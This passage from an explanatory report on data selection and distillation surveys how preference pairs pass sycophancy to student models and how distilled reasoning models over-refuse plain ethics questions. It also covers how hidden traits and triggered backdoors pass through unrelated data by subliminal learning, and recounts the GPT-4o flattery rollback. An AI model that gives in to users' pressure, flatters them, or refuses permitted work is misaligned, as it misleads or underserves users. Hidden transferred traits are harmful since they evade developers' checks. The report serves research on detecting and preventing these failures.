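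| then DPO on the same prompts, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 27.0% |

Most of the harm came from training on the pairs labelled by strength. The clearest comparison is between the two Tülu 3 results at the bottom, which use the same student and prompts. The original pairs, which GPT-4o had labelled, lowered the rate, while the pairs labelled by strength more than doubled it. The two datasets also differ in which models wrote the responses, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

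SFT on the chosen responses raised the sycophancy rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other training methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised it at least as much as DPO, to between 32.4% and 44.5%, so replacing DPO with one of them would not avoid the problem. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated sycophancy but also cut the student's MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the student often failed to state an answer within the length limit.

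### Why the difference passes to the student

The form of the DPO loss helps explain the transfer. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. The best guess about which response was chosen then depends only on how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to have written each. As Blank and colleagues point out, the reward that fits such labels best is $\log(p_C/p_R)$. In DPO, a response's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio of the student's probability to the frozen copy's. Setting the two rewards equal gives the student that would fit the data perfectly:

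$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula has no term for quality, so the student becomes more likely to do anything that $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not the developer considers it an improvement.

The formula also allows the student to go further than either model. Suppose the student and $R$ each give in to pressure 10% of the time, while $C$ gives in 20% of the time. Counting only whether a response gives in, a perfect fit would raise the student's rate to 20% with $\beta = 1$ and to 36% with $\beta = 0.5$. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

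The formula only describes how the student's responses to the training prompts change, and the training data contains almost no conversations in which a user disputes an answer. The student must have generalized from some other difference between the two Qwen models, but nobody has identified that difference.

To test the explanation, the team trained 15 more students on pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, sometimes using the smaller model's responses as the chosen ones. They predicted each student's sycophancy from the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's sycophancy rate to the rejected model's. This accounted for 76% of the variation between students.

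Model size could also explain the published results, because the larger model in a pair is usually the more sycophantic one. The ratio of parameter counts fits these results slightly better than the ratio of sycophancy rates does, accounting for about 82% of the variation. The two ratios give different predictions for only two pairs of models, and each is correct for one of them.

- Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%). Preferring its responses still raised the student's rate to 24.5%, while preferring the 4B model's lowered it to 6.6%. Size predicts this result and sycophancy does not.
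- OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than the 32B version (46.4% against 27.1%). Preferring the 7B model's responses raised the student's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the 32B model's left it at 11.9%. Here sycophancy makes the right prediction.

Labelling by strength carries the same risk under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, which in practice means letting a judge choose from a large pool. If size is the cause, matching the two models' sycophancy won't be enough. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B have similar sycophancy rates, at 26.3% and 24.2%, but preferring the 3B model's responses still raised the student's rate from 12.5% to 21.9%. The judged half of the Olmo data also did some harm, so a developer who follows this advice should still measure the student's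 sycophancy after training.

The size of the problem also depends on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues tried six further challenges in which the user names a particular wrong answer. After SFT, the Olmo model already gave in to 97.5% of these, which left little room for an increase. Tülu 3 8B gave in to 71.4% after SFT but only 59.7% after training on the pairs labelled by strength, so on this measure the pairs made it less sycophantic. The order of the two Qwen3 models also changes, with the 0.6B model giving in more often than the 32B one (59.1% to 54.0%). Blank and colleagues say that the wording mostly preserves the ranking of models and so doesn't affect their conclusions, but for Tülu 3 it reverses the direction of the effect. The study is good evidence that these pairs make a student abandon its answer when someone simply calls it wrong, and weaker evidence about sycophancy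 in general.

### Why filtering the pairs did not help

Blank and colleagues found no sycophantic examples that could be deleted to fix the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those pairs both responses did as the user asked. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, also rated how far each response endorsed the user's opinion. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A developer reading these pairs would reasonably have concluded that they discourage sycophancy.

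The team then tried two automatic methods. The first compares the difference in activations between the two responses in each pair with the change in the model's activations during DPO, and removes the pairs whose difference best matches that change. In earlier work by the method's inventors, removing 30,000 pairs this way reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 had little effect. The second method picks the pairs that a model prompted to yield to pressure would favor most strongly. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced at most 3 points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones, and removing the highest-scoring pairs did not help.

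Sycophancy rose with the number of training pairs, from 14.3% after 10,000 randomly chosen pairs labelled by strength to 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so filtering out a few bad examples would do little to reduce it. Changing which models write the responses is easier than repairing the dataset afterwards.

The study covers student models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two families and tests them only on factual multiple-choice questions. It doesn't measure flattery, which earlier research found to be separate from this kind of agreement inside a model.

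### Safer teachers and less safe students

Choosing a teacher for its safety instead of its general ability might protect the student's safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained three students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The conditions should have favored this approach, because o1-mini gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of the prompts in a multilingual test, fewer than any of the students. The table shows the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe response.

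| Student | Before training | All of the teacher's responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe responses after learning from the safer teacher, although Llama's increase was not statistically significant. The team attributes part of this to "boundary responses", in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply declining. A judge model classified a third of the responses as boundary responses. When the team trained new students only on simple refusals, two of the three became safer than they had been before training.

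Removing the boundary responses may not be the only reason for the better results. The filtered dataset was also smaller, and less training might have done less damage. A student trained on simple refusals may also learn only to decline, and so refuse harmless requests too, which these figures don't measure. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.4% to about 62% with either version of the data.

When o1-mini answers a delicate question carefully, its answer may be the better response. But a small student model that imitates such answers could learn to engage with the subject without learning when to stop. Training on them would then fail for the same reason as training on a strong teacher's long reasoning, which small students copied without matching the teacher's accuracy.

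*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tests deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model (the teacher) receives a written safety policy and works out how it applies to a request. A student then learns from the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answer, without seeing the policy. Across seven teachers and six students, larger teachers gave safer responses to the training prompts, but neither a teacher's size nor its own safety reliably predicted how safe its students would be. Weak teachers also harmed their students' general performance, which fell by about half in Qwen 2.5 14B after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

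Many of the unsafe responses in this experiment seem to come from the student's earlier training, in which case no choice of teacher could have prevented them. A student that gave an unsafe response often gave a safe one on most other attempts at the same prompt. Its unsafe responses also stayed closer than its safe ones to what the original student would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked, from eight responses, the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. Averaged over all the models, this reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks but lowered MMLU results by about 11%.

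### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

Developers usually distil a model to improve its ordinary skills, using data with no harmful prompts. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, each with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. The small models learned from both the example answers and the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each token.

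They compared two formats for the same data, plain text and a chat template. The template adds special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, as in a deployed assistant. After training, they tested every student with the chat template.

| Student | Format in training | Usefulness | Attacks that succeed, SORRY-Bench | Attacks that succeed, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 19.8 | 26.7% | 12.2% |
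| | Plain text | 24.8 | 27.4% | 29.8% |
| | Chat template | 29.0 | 30.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Before training | 22.4 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| | Plain text | 23.6 | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| | Chat template | 30.2 | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Before training | 22.5 | 36.3% | 17.7% |
| | Plain text | 24.0 | 34.9% | 17.8% |
| | Chat template | 29.0 | 41.0% | 30.8% |

Usefulness here is the average word overlap between the student's answers and reference answers on four sets of instructions. A developer using that score would have picked the chat template for all three students. The chat template was also the less safe choice for every student on each of the team's four safety benchmarks, two of which are in the table.

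A test by Budathoki and colleagues suggests that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters most, although they conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Attacks on the Gemma student succeeded 51.4% of the time on SORRY-Bench when both models used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher used it, and 18.3% when only the student did. Perhaps a student learns much less from a teacher that uses a different format, and the safety loss grows with the amount learned. This remains a guess because the team does not report how useful the students with mixed formats were.

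Training on plain text did almost no harm to Qwen, but it more than doubled the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama. It therefore makes sense to retest refusals after any distillation, even when the data is harmless.

### Bias, privacy and knowing when not to answer

Safety tests of reasoning models rarely cover much beyond refusals. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary instruction-following models with reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped the reasoning models by whether developers had used SFT on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger reasoning model. Mathematics scores rose considerably, for example from 49.8% to 70.8% on MATH-500. The table gives some of the other results, averaged within each group. All are percentages except the toxicity score, which comes from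 an automatic classifier.

| Measure | Original models | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Responses with stereotypes, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Plain ethics questions refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Personal details leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | – | 5.1 |
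| Questions about events after training declined | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

The distilled models were worse than the original models on some qualities and better on others. Their responses contained stereotypes about twice as often, and they refused almost a third of simple questions about whether an action was wrong. But they were only slightly more toxic, and they protected privacy much better, leaking fewer personal details in all three versions of the privacy test, including one that encouraged them to leak.

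The last row is this study's closest measure of calibration. The questions concern late 2025, after every model's training data ended, so a calibrated model should usually decline to answer. The original models answered only 5.2% correctly. The distilled models declined a third as often as the original models, so they probably gave many more wrong answers. The study did not collect confidence ratings from the models, so it can't show whether their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The SFT models declined most of the late-2025 questions, but they also declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which they could have learned about in training, so their refusals are not evidence of calibration.

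The SFT and distillation groups both learned from written reasoning, but their results are very different, so the particular models and datasets probably matter at least as much as the method.

Kini and colleagues suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to check how far training has moved a model. It measures how differently the old and new models assign probabilities to the same responses, and the models with the largest values tended to show the worst losses. But it is an unreliable warning, because it measures how much a model has changed and not whether the change is bad. On the toxicity prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had moved slightly further than the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346), but toxicity rose by 2.6 points in the distilled group and 13.7 points in the reinforcement learning group.

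### Subliminal learning

The pairs in the sycophancy experiment contained ordinary conversations, which might have included unnoticed hints of the teachers' habits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The teacher, given a prompt describing it as obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers. The student trains only on these numbers, which contain no references to cats, yet it sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal or brings cats into unrelated answers.

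Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen 2.5 7B. Another team later found it in a Gemma 3 model. The trait is evidently carried by statistical patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. A filter that removes every mention of cats, or a judge that screens for sycophantic answers, checks only the meaning, so it can approve data that still carries the trait.

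Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect is less of a risk for developers who train all of a model's parameters. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. However, it can't account for the sycophancy results, because Blank and colleagues trained all the parameters of their Olmo students.

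More recent work extends the effect beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated text. The study also reports that backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a specific trigger, can transfer. An ordinary test would miss a backdoor unless it happened to include the trigger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait can also strengthen similar traits in the student, sometimes more than it strengthens the original trait. Testing a student only for the teacher's known faults may therefore miss some of what it picked up.

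Having a judge score the student's own responses doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, without any text from the judge. The judge's hidden preference still reached the student through the scores. Kim and Choi did not detect any transfer when the judge was built on a different model, so a judge from another family seems safer. It also avoids the tendency of reward models to favor their own family's responses.

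It is less clear whether a developer should also avoid teachers related to the student. Students often learn easily from a related teacher's data, and they can still pick up unwanted traits from a teacher in another family. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, sycophancy passed from Qwen models to Olmo and Tülu students.

Comparing trained models might reveal a hidden trait that filtering the text can't find. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes training a student on each of several datasets from the same teacher and looking for a change that is unusually consistent across them. The skills a student learns should vary with the dataset, while a trait of the teacher should appear every time. The method produces a direction inside the model, and a person then has to find out what that direction does, for example by pushing the model along it and watching how its behavior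 changes. The method can miss a trait that different datasets transfer in different ways. It can also confuse a trait with a skill if the skill depends on the trait, although solving problems rarely requires a preference or a tendency to flatter.

### Which qualities rise with capability

Some aligned qualities do improve as models become more capable, and a high aggregate score is evidence of those. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Its main concern was that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. For someone selecting data, the finding is partly reassuring, because a more capable model often does better on those safety benchmarks too.

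Only part of harmlessness follows this pattern in the models that Geng and colleagues used as teachers. Refusal of plainly unsafe requests rises with size in both families, from 74.7 to 85.6 for Llama and from 71.7 to 82.1 to 87.4 for Qwen. Resistance to jailbreaks also rises with size for Llama, but for Qwen it rises from 66.8 to 71.1 and then falls to 57.6. A larger model may be better both at recognizing unsafe requests and at following the instructions in a jailbreak.

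How well the score reflects honesty depends on how one measures honesty. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is one of the eleven benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, and their student model's score on it rose along with the rest. But Gutierrez and colleagues found that the ordinary aggregate was a very weak guide to honesty as judged by reward models. An aggregate is probably a fairly good guide to whether a model has learned what is true, but a much weaker guide to whether its replies in conversation reflect it.

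Sycophancy, however, was almost uncorrelated with MMLU accuracy (about −0.08) across the nine teacher models that Blank and colleagues tested. Qwen3 32B and OLMo 2 32B both scored well on MMLU (79.4% and 71.6%), but OLMo gave in to pressure twice as often. The more capable model was also more sycophantic within the Llama family and between the largest and smallest Qwen3 models, so a developer who chooses the highest scorer from either family is likely to get a more sycophantic teacher. The evidence on calibration is thinner, but the distilled models that Kini and colleagues tested became better at mathematics and worse at recognizing questions they couldn't answer.

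Even a strong correlation between benchmark scores and safety across models is weak evidence of how a particular dataset will affect a particular student. Models that differ in capability usually differ in safety training too, since large developers tend to invest in both. A preference dataset may improve a student's measured skills without adding any safety training. Across the five versions of Tülu 3, the benchmark average and jailbreak resistance moved in exactly opposite directions.

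The correlations can still help a developer decide which safety tests to add. If a safety benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the aggregate, the aggregate accounts for 81% of the variation in the benchmark's scores, so running the benchmark adds little information about which model to use. A test of sycophancy or jailbreak resistance is more useful because the aggregate predicts its results poorly.

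## Choosing datasets by the scores of models trained on them

In data ablation, a developer trains one student model on each dataset and compares the students' benchmark scores, so the developer doesn't have to guess which responses are better or teach more. The method still relies on the benchmark measuring what the developer wants. Comparing more datasets also makes it more likely that the highest score is partly due to luck or to a narrow fit with the benchmark.

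### The OpenThoughts-Agent pipeline

Raoof and colleagues' comparison of five teachers, in which GPT-5.3-Codex came last, was part of a larger project, OpenThoughts-Agent. They built training data for agents in six steps: finding tasks, mixing the sources, rewriting the tasks, filtering them, choosing a teacher, and filtering the teacher's trajectories. At every step, they trained a new student for each option, tested it on the same three benchmarks, and generally carried the best option forward. Training each student took 160 GPU-hours, and the team ran each one three times on each benchmark.

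The ranking again used the normalized average, which is the mean of an option's three z-scores. Each z-score measures how many standard deviations the option's score is above or below the average for all options.

The first step compared 95 sources of tasks. The scores of models trained on them have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 on Terminal-Bench, so a one-point lead on Terminal-Bench counted about three times as much in the ranking as one on SWE-bench Verified. Questions from SuperUser, a website where people ask for help with computers, ranked second with a plain average of 13.6, ahead of R2E-Gym, a set of software repair tasks that ranked sixth with an average of 16.3.

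| Source of tasks | SWE-bench Verified | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Smith (ranked 1st) | 32.3 | 17.6 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| SuperUser (2nd) | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| AgentTuning-OS (95th) | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| SWE-Smith, in the mixing experiment | 30.7 | 14.8 | 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Best four sources mixed | 29.3 | 17.0 | 8.2 | 18.2 |

SWE-Smith consists of synthetic bug-fixing tasks much like those in SWE-bench, and the model trained on it scored far higher on SWE-bench than on Terminal-Bench. In the mixing experiment, a blend of the four best sources lost 1.4 points on SWE-bench and gained 3.7 on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench gain is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The blend's 1.5-point lead in the plain average is only 1.3 standard errors.

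Some of the later steps made little difference. None of the six ways of rewriting the tasks reliably beat leaving them alone. Keeping the tasks to which GPT-5 gave the longest responses produced a plain average of 17.4, compared with 14.1 for a random selection. But keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random selection, with an average of 16.0. That 1.9-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and a team that had tried only the shortest-response filter might have mistaken it for an improvement.

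Removing trajectories with fewer than five turns helped more convincingly. Longer trajectories contain more text, so the team repeated the test with about 145 million tokens in each dataset. Training on the filtered data still gave an average score of 18.0, against 14.5 for a random sample.

The best dataset also depended on the training method. The team compared eight sources of tasks for reinforcement learning, and the best was pymethods2test, a collection of short programming problems that had ranked 85th of 95 for SFT. SWE-Smith, which had ranked first for SFT, came sixth. The student had already learned from SWE-Smith trajectories before the reinforcement learning began, which may explain why more tasks of that kind helped less. A dataset's rank in one stage of training may therefore not carry over to another.

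### The winner's curse

When a developer picks the highest of many noisy scores, that score is probably too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose all 95 sources were equally good and each measured score had a standard error $\sigma$ of 1.7 points, which is typical of the better sources on SWE-bench. The best score would then exceed the true value by an average of

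$$\sigma\, e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.2 for five candidates, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for 95. The best of 95 identical sources would therefore look about 4 points better than it was.

The real sources differed by much more than that. SWE-Smith scored 32.3 on SWE-bench, 23 points above the average source, so luck can explain only a small part of its lead. If the true scores and the errors are both roughly normal, the best estimate of a source's true score is

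$$m + \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}\right)(s - m)$$

where $s$ is the measured score, and $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. For SWE-Smith the factor in brackets is 0.91 and the estimate is 30.2. When SWE-Smith appeared again in the mixing experiment, it scored 30.7.

SWE-Smith's scores on the other two benchmarks also fell, which lowered its plain average from 18.8 to 16.7. The paper doesn't say whether the team trained a new student or only retested the old one, and a fall of this size could be chance. But it illustrates how the winner's curse can mislead. The four-source blend averaged 18.2, so a developer who compared it with SWE-Smith's original average would have kept the single source.

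Luck affects Terminal-Bench scores more, because the sources differ less on that benchmark. The typical standard error is about 1.1 points, so roughly a third of the variation between sources is noise. The formula reduces SuperUser's 10.9, the highest of the 95 scores, to about 9. Averaging z-scores gives this noisier benchmark as much influence as SWE-bench.

These standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs on the same data, because they cover only repeated tests of one trained model. Three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs in the same project had averages between 19.7 and 21.7. A developer can correct for luck in both testing and training by training new students on the top few datasets and comparing only the new scores.

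### Results on held-out benchmarks

Retesting on the same benchmarks corrects for luck, but it can't show whether a dataset helps much on others. Raoof and colleagues therefore set aside five other benchmarks until they had finished designing the pipeline. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories to make OpenThinkerAgent-32B and compared it with Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the strongest earlier model with open training data. Nvidia had trained the same Qwen model on 264,000 examples.

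| Benchmark | Used to select data? | Qwen3-32B | OpenThinkerAgent | Nemotron-Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 29.1 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| OT-TBLite | Yes | 13.7 | 41.3 | 48.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Yes | 7.5 | 26.2 | 25.1 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | No | 28.9 | 32.4 | 24.9 |
| BFCL-Parity (calling functions) | No | 68.3 | 85.9 | 69.1 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | No | 6.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
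| GAIA-127 (research questions) | No | 9.7 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (company filings) | No | 9.3 | 44.0 | 40.7 |

The results are encouraging for data ablation. OpenThinkerAgent scored higher than the original Qwen model by an average of about 24 points on the three benchmarks used to select the data and 22 on the five held-out ones. If the pipeline had mainly picked data that suited the selection benchmarks, the held-out gain should have been much smaller.

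OpenThinkerAgent's lead over Nemotron-Terminal is less secure. Raoof and colleagues report that it averaged 44.8 to Nemotron-Terminal's 40.9 over seven benchmarks, but these leave out OT-TBLite, where Nemotron-Terminal was 7.3 points ahead. Including it reduces the lead from 3.9 points to 2.5. OpenThinkerAgent also lost by 14.8 points on MedAgentBench, where the standard errors are about one point. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter models trained on the two datasets showed a similar gap (36.2 to 48.6). Unlike MedAgentBench, none of the three selection benchmarks involves a database of patient records, so the selection process did not favor data that would help with one.

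All five held-out benchmarks test how well agents perform tasks, so they can show whether better terminal skills carry over to finance but not whether the student has become more sycophantic. Data ablation also can't correct a faulty benchmark. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later revised 28 of the 89 tasks that Raoof and colleagues had used, in some cases because the tests didn't match the instructions. The revisions changed some leading agents' scores by up to 12 points, although a Qwen model rose by only 3 when retested.

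### Selecting pretraining text to match a benchmark

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose filters for pretraining text. They try a filter, train a model on the text that remains, and adjust the filter if the model scores poorly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that this process already indirectly selects data for the benchmarks. The study, from researchers at Apple, introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that selects data for them explicitly.

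BETR starts with more than 14,000 questions from the training sets of ten common benchmarks, which the study calls Core. They include MMLU, the commonsense test HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA. The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts the questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar numbers.
2. For each question, BETR ranks the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it achieves for any question.
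3. A small classifier learns to recognize the top 10% of these documents. BETR then applies the classifier to the whole collection, which can contain trillions of tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth.

The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes to measure the benefit. Models trained on BETR's selection needed 35% to 55% of the computation to reach the same Core accuracy as those trained on the best existing selections. BETR chose documents that resembled the benchmarks' training questions. Using the test questions instead changed average accuracy by just 0.1 points, so the benefit didn't come from test questions leaking into the data.

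The researchers then tested 7-billion-parameter models on Noncore, their name for a set of 39 benchmarks outside Core. The table compares BETR with DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filter, on the same collection of web text.

| Selection method | Core average | Noncore average |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |

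The dataset that was best by 1.7 points on the ten Core benchmarks was 2.1 points worse than DCLM-Baseline on the other 39. DCLM-Baseline may have had an advantage on those 39, because they come from the DCLM project's own test suite and the project chose its filter by testing candidates against benchmarks. The dataset in the third row had a more obvious advantage there, because BETR selected its documents with the Noncore questions. But BETR's own selection had the advantage on Core, and a developer who looked only at those ten scores would not have seen the loss on the other 39.

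Selecting documents for one benchmark at a time made the trade-offs much larger. A model trained on documents chosen to resemble HellaSwag questions scored 61.5 on HellaSwag but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, and 15.6 on TriviaQA. When BETR selected documents for all ten benchmarks together, the model scored 59.9 on HellaSwag, 48.9 on MMLU and 40.4 on TriviaQA.

Targeting more benchmarks with BETR improved scores on tasks outside the targets. The average Core score stayed about the same as the researchers went from one Noncore target to five, then rose steadily as they added the rest. A team that selects data with two or three benchmarks may therefore see little benefit on other tasks from adding one or two more.

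### How much of a gain comes from matching words

One reason for these results may be surprisingly simple. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often words appear in the training text and in a benchmark, using the cross-entropy

$$H(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

Here $Q(w)$ is the fraction of words in the benchmark that are $w$, and $P(w)$ is the same fraction for the training text. A word that makes up a thousandth of the training text adds about 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and one that makes up a millionth adds about 20. The average is therefore lower when the benchmark's common words are also common in the training text. The measure ignores word order and meaning.

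The team trained models from scratch on several public collections of web text. On each of ten benchmarks, the collections whose words matched the benchmark better generally produced more accurate models. For example, C4 matched the words in HellaSwag better than DCLM or FineWeb-Edu did, and the model trained on it scored higher on HellaSwag, even though C4 is older and developers usually consider it lower in quality.

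The collections differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single collection. They kept the 20% of documents that best matched the words in seven commonsense and science benchmarks, then trained models on 70 billion tokens. They also tested the models on four benchmarks they had not used to select documents. The table gives the results for FineWeb-Edu, averaged over three training runs.

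| Model size and data | Seven targeted benchmarks | Four held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion, random documents | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| 1.34 billion, best-matching words | 61.9 | 43.4 |
| 3.33 billion, random documents | 62.8 | 44.9 |
| 3.33 billion, best-matching words | 64.6 | 45.6 |

Most of the gain was on the targeted benchmarks. On DCLM text, stricter selection steadily raised accuracy on the seven targets, while accuracy on the other four fluctuated without a trend. When Kim and colleagues used BETR to target the same seven benchmarks, the average score rose on those benchmarks but fell on the held-out ones.

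Leaked test questions seem to explain only a small part of this. After the team removed DCLM documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark and trained again, the smaller model kept 3.4 points of its 4.1-point gain. The scoring method is a more likely explanation. The test software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one, rather than having the model write an answer, so familiarity with the benchmark's vocabulary can directly raise its score.

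Some of the gain may still come from real learning, since text that shares a benchmark's words often shares its subject. Word matching also failed to predict which collection would do better on tests of grammar and arithmetic, so it can't fully explain benchmark performance. Kim and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their results don't show whether the effect persists after supervised fine-tuning. But if a filter that only counts words can add two to four points, a gain of that size doesn't by itself show that one dataset has higher quality than another.

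### Whether small trials predict large ones

Most developers run data ablations with small models and small datasets, then train a much larger model on the data that scored best. This works only if the datasets rank roughly the same at the larger scale.

Raoof and colleagues' mixing experiment gives some support for using small trials to choose data for larger runs. With an 8-billion-parameter student and 10,000 trajectories, mixtures of the best four and best eight sources had similar scores, and a mixture of sixteen did worse on average. With a 32-billion-parameter student and 100,000 trajectories, the mixture of sixteen again did worst, averaging 31.4, compared with 36.9 for eight sources and 34.7 for four.

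The small trials were misleading about rewriting tasks, which made no reliable difference with 10,000 trajectories. Repetition was hardly a problem at that size, so the trials couldn't have shown the value of reducing it. One of the four chosen sources, a set of questions about the cryptocurrency Tezos, has only 997 different tasks, and each would have to appear about 25 times in a dataset of 100,000. The team rewrote them into more than 21,000 versions, and the model's SWE-bench score rose from 45.3 to 55.7, with smaller gains on the other two benchmarks. Rewriting may not account for the whole gain, because the new dataset also gave more weight to tasks that needed long answers.

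The BETR study found a more regular effect of size. Models trained with $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations did best when the filter kept about 3% of the web text. The trend suggests that the best share would be about 30% at $10^{23}$ operations, which is more computation than any model in the study used. A filter tuned on small models would therefore discard too much text for a large one.

Small models may also be unable to do the test. In the BETR experiments, the smallest setting at which most datasets produced better-than-guessing results on MMLU was a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. Below that, differences in MMLU accuracy are mostly noise. The researchers instead measured how well each model predicted the text of the benchmark, which improves smoothly even while accuracy is stuck at chance, and then estimated how that measure translates into accuracy for larger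 models.

This approach requires many training runs per dataset (53 in the BETR study), and not everyone thinks it is worth the computation. According to that study, an earlier project, DataDecide, compared the two approaches and recommended running all trials at a single model size. A reasonable compromise is to compare most options at one size and repeat the closest comparisons at a second, especially for settings such as filter strictness, whose best value is likely to depend on size.

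### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and initially explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A few days later, OpenAI explained in a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

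OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results generally looked good, both in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, however, thought the model seemed "slightly off". The company conceded, in a passage quoted in the news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

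The case shows the risk of judging new training data by tests that don't measure the quality the data damages. The offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. The A/B tests were a poor check because they measured whether users liked the model, and the thumbs-up ratings had trained it on much the same thing. If flattery pleases users at first, it raises both the ratings and the A/B results. The same problem arises when a developer trains a student model on one LLM judge's preferences and then evaluates it with the same judge.

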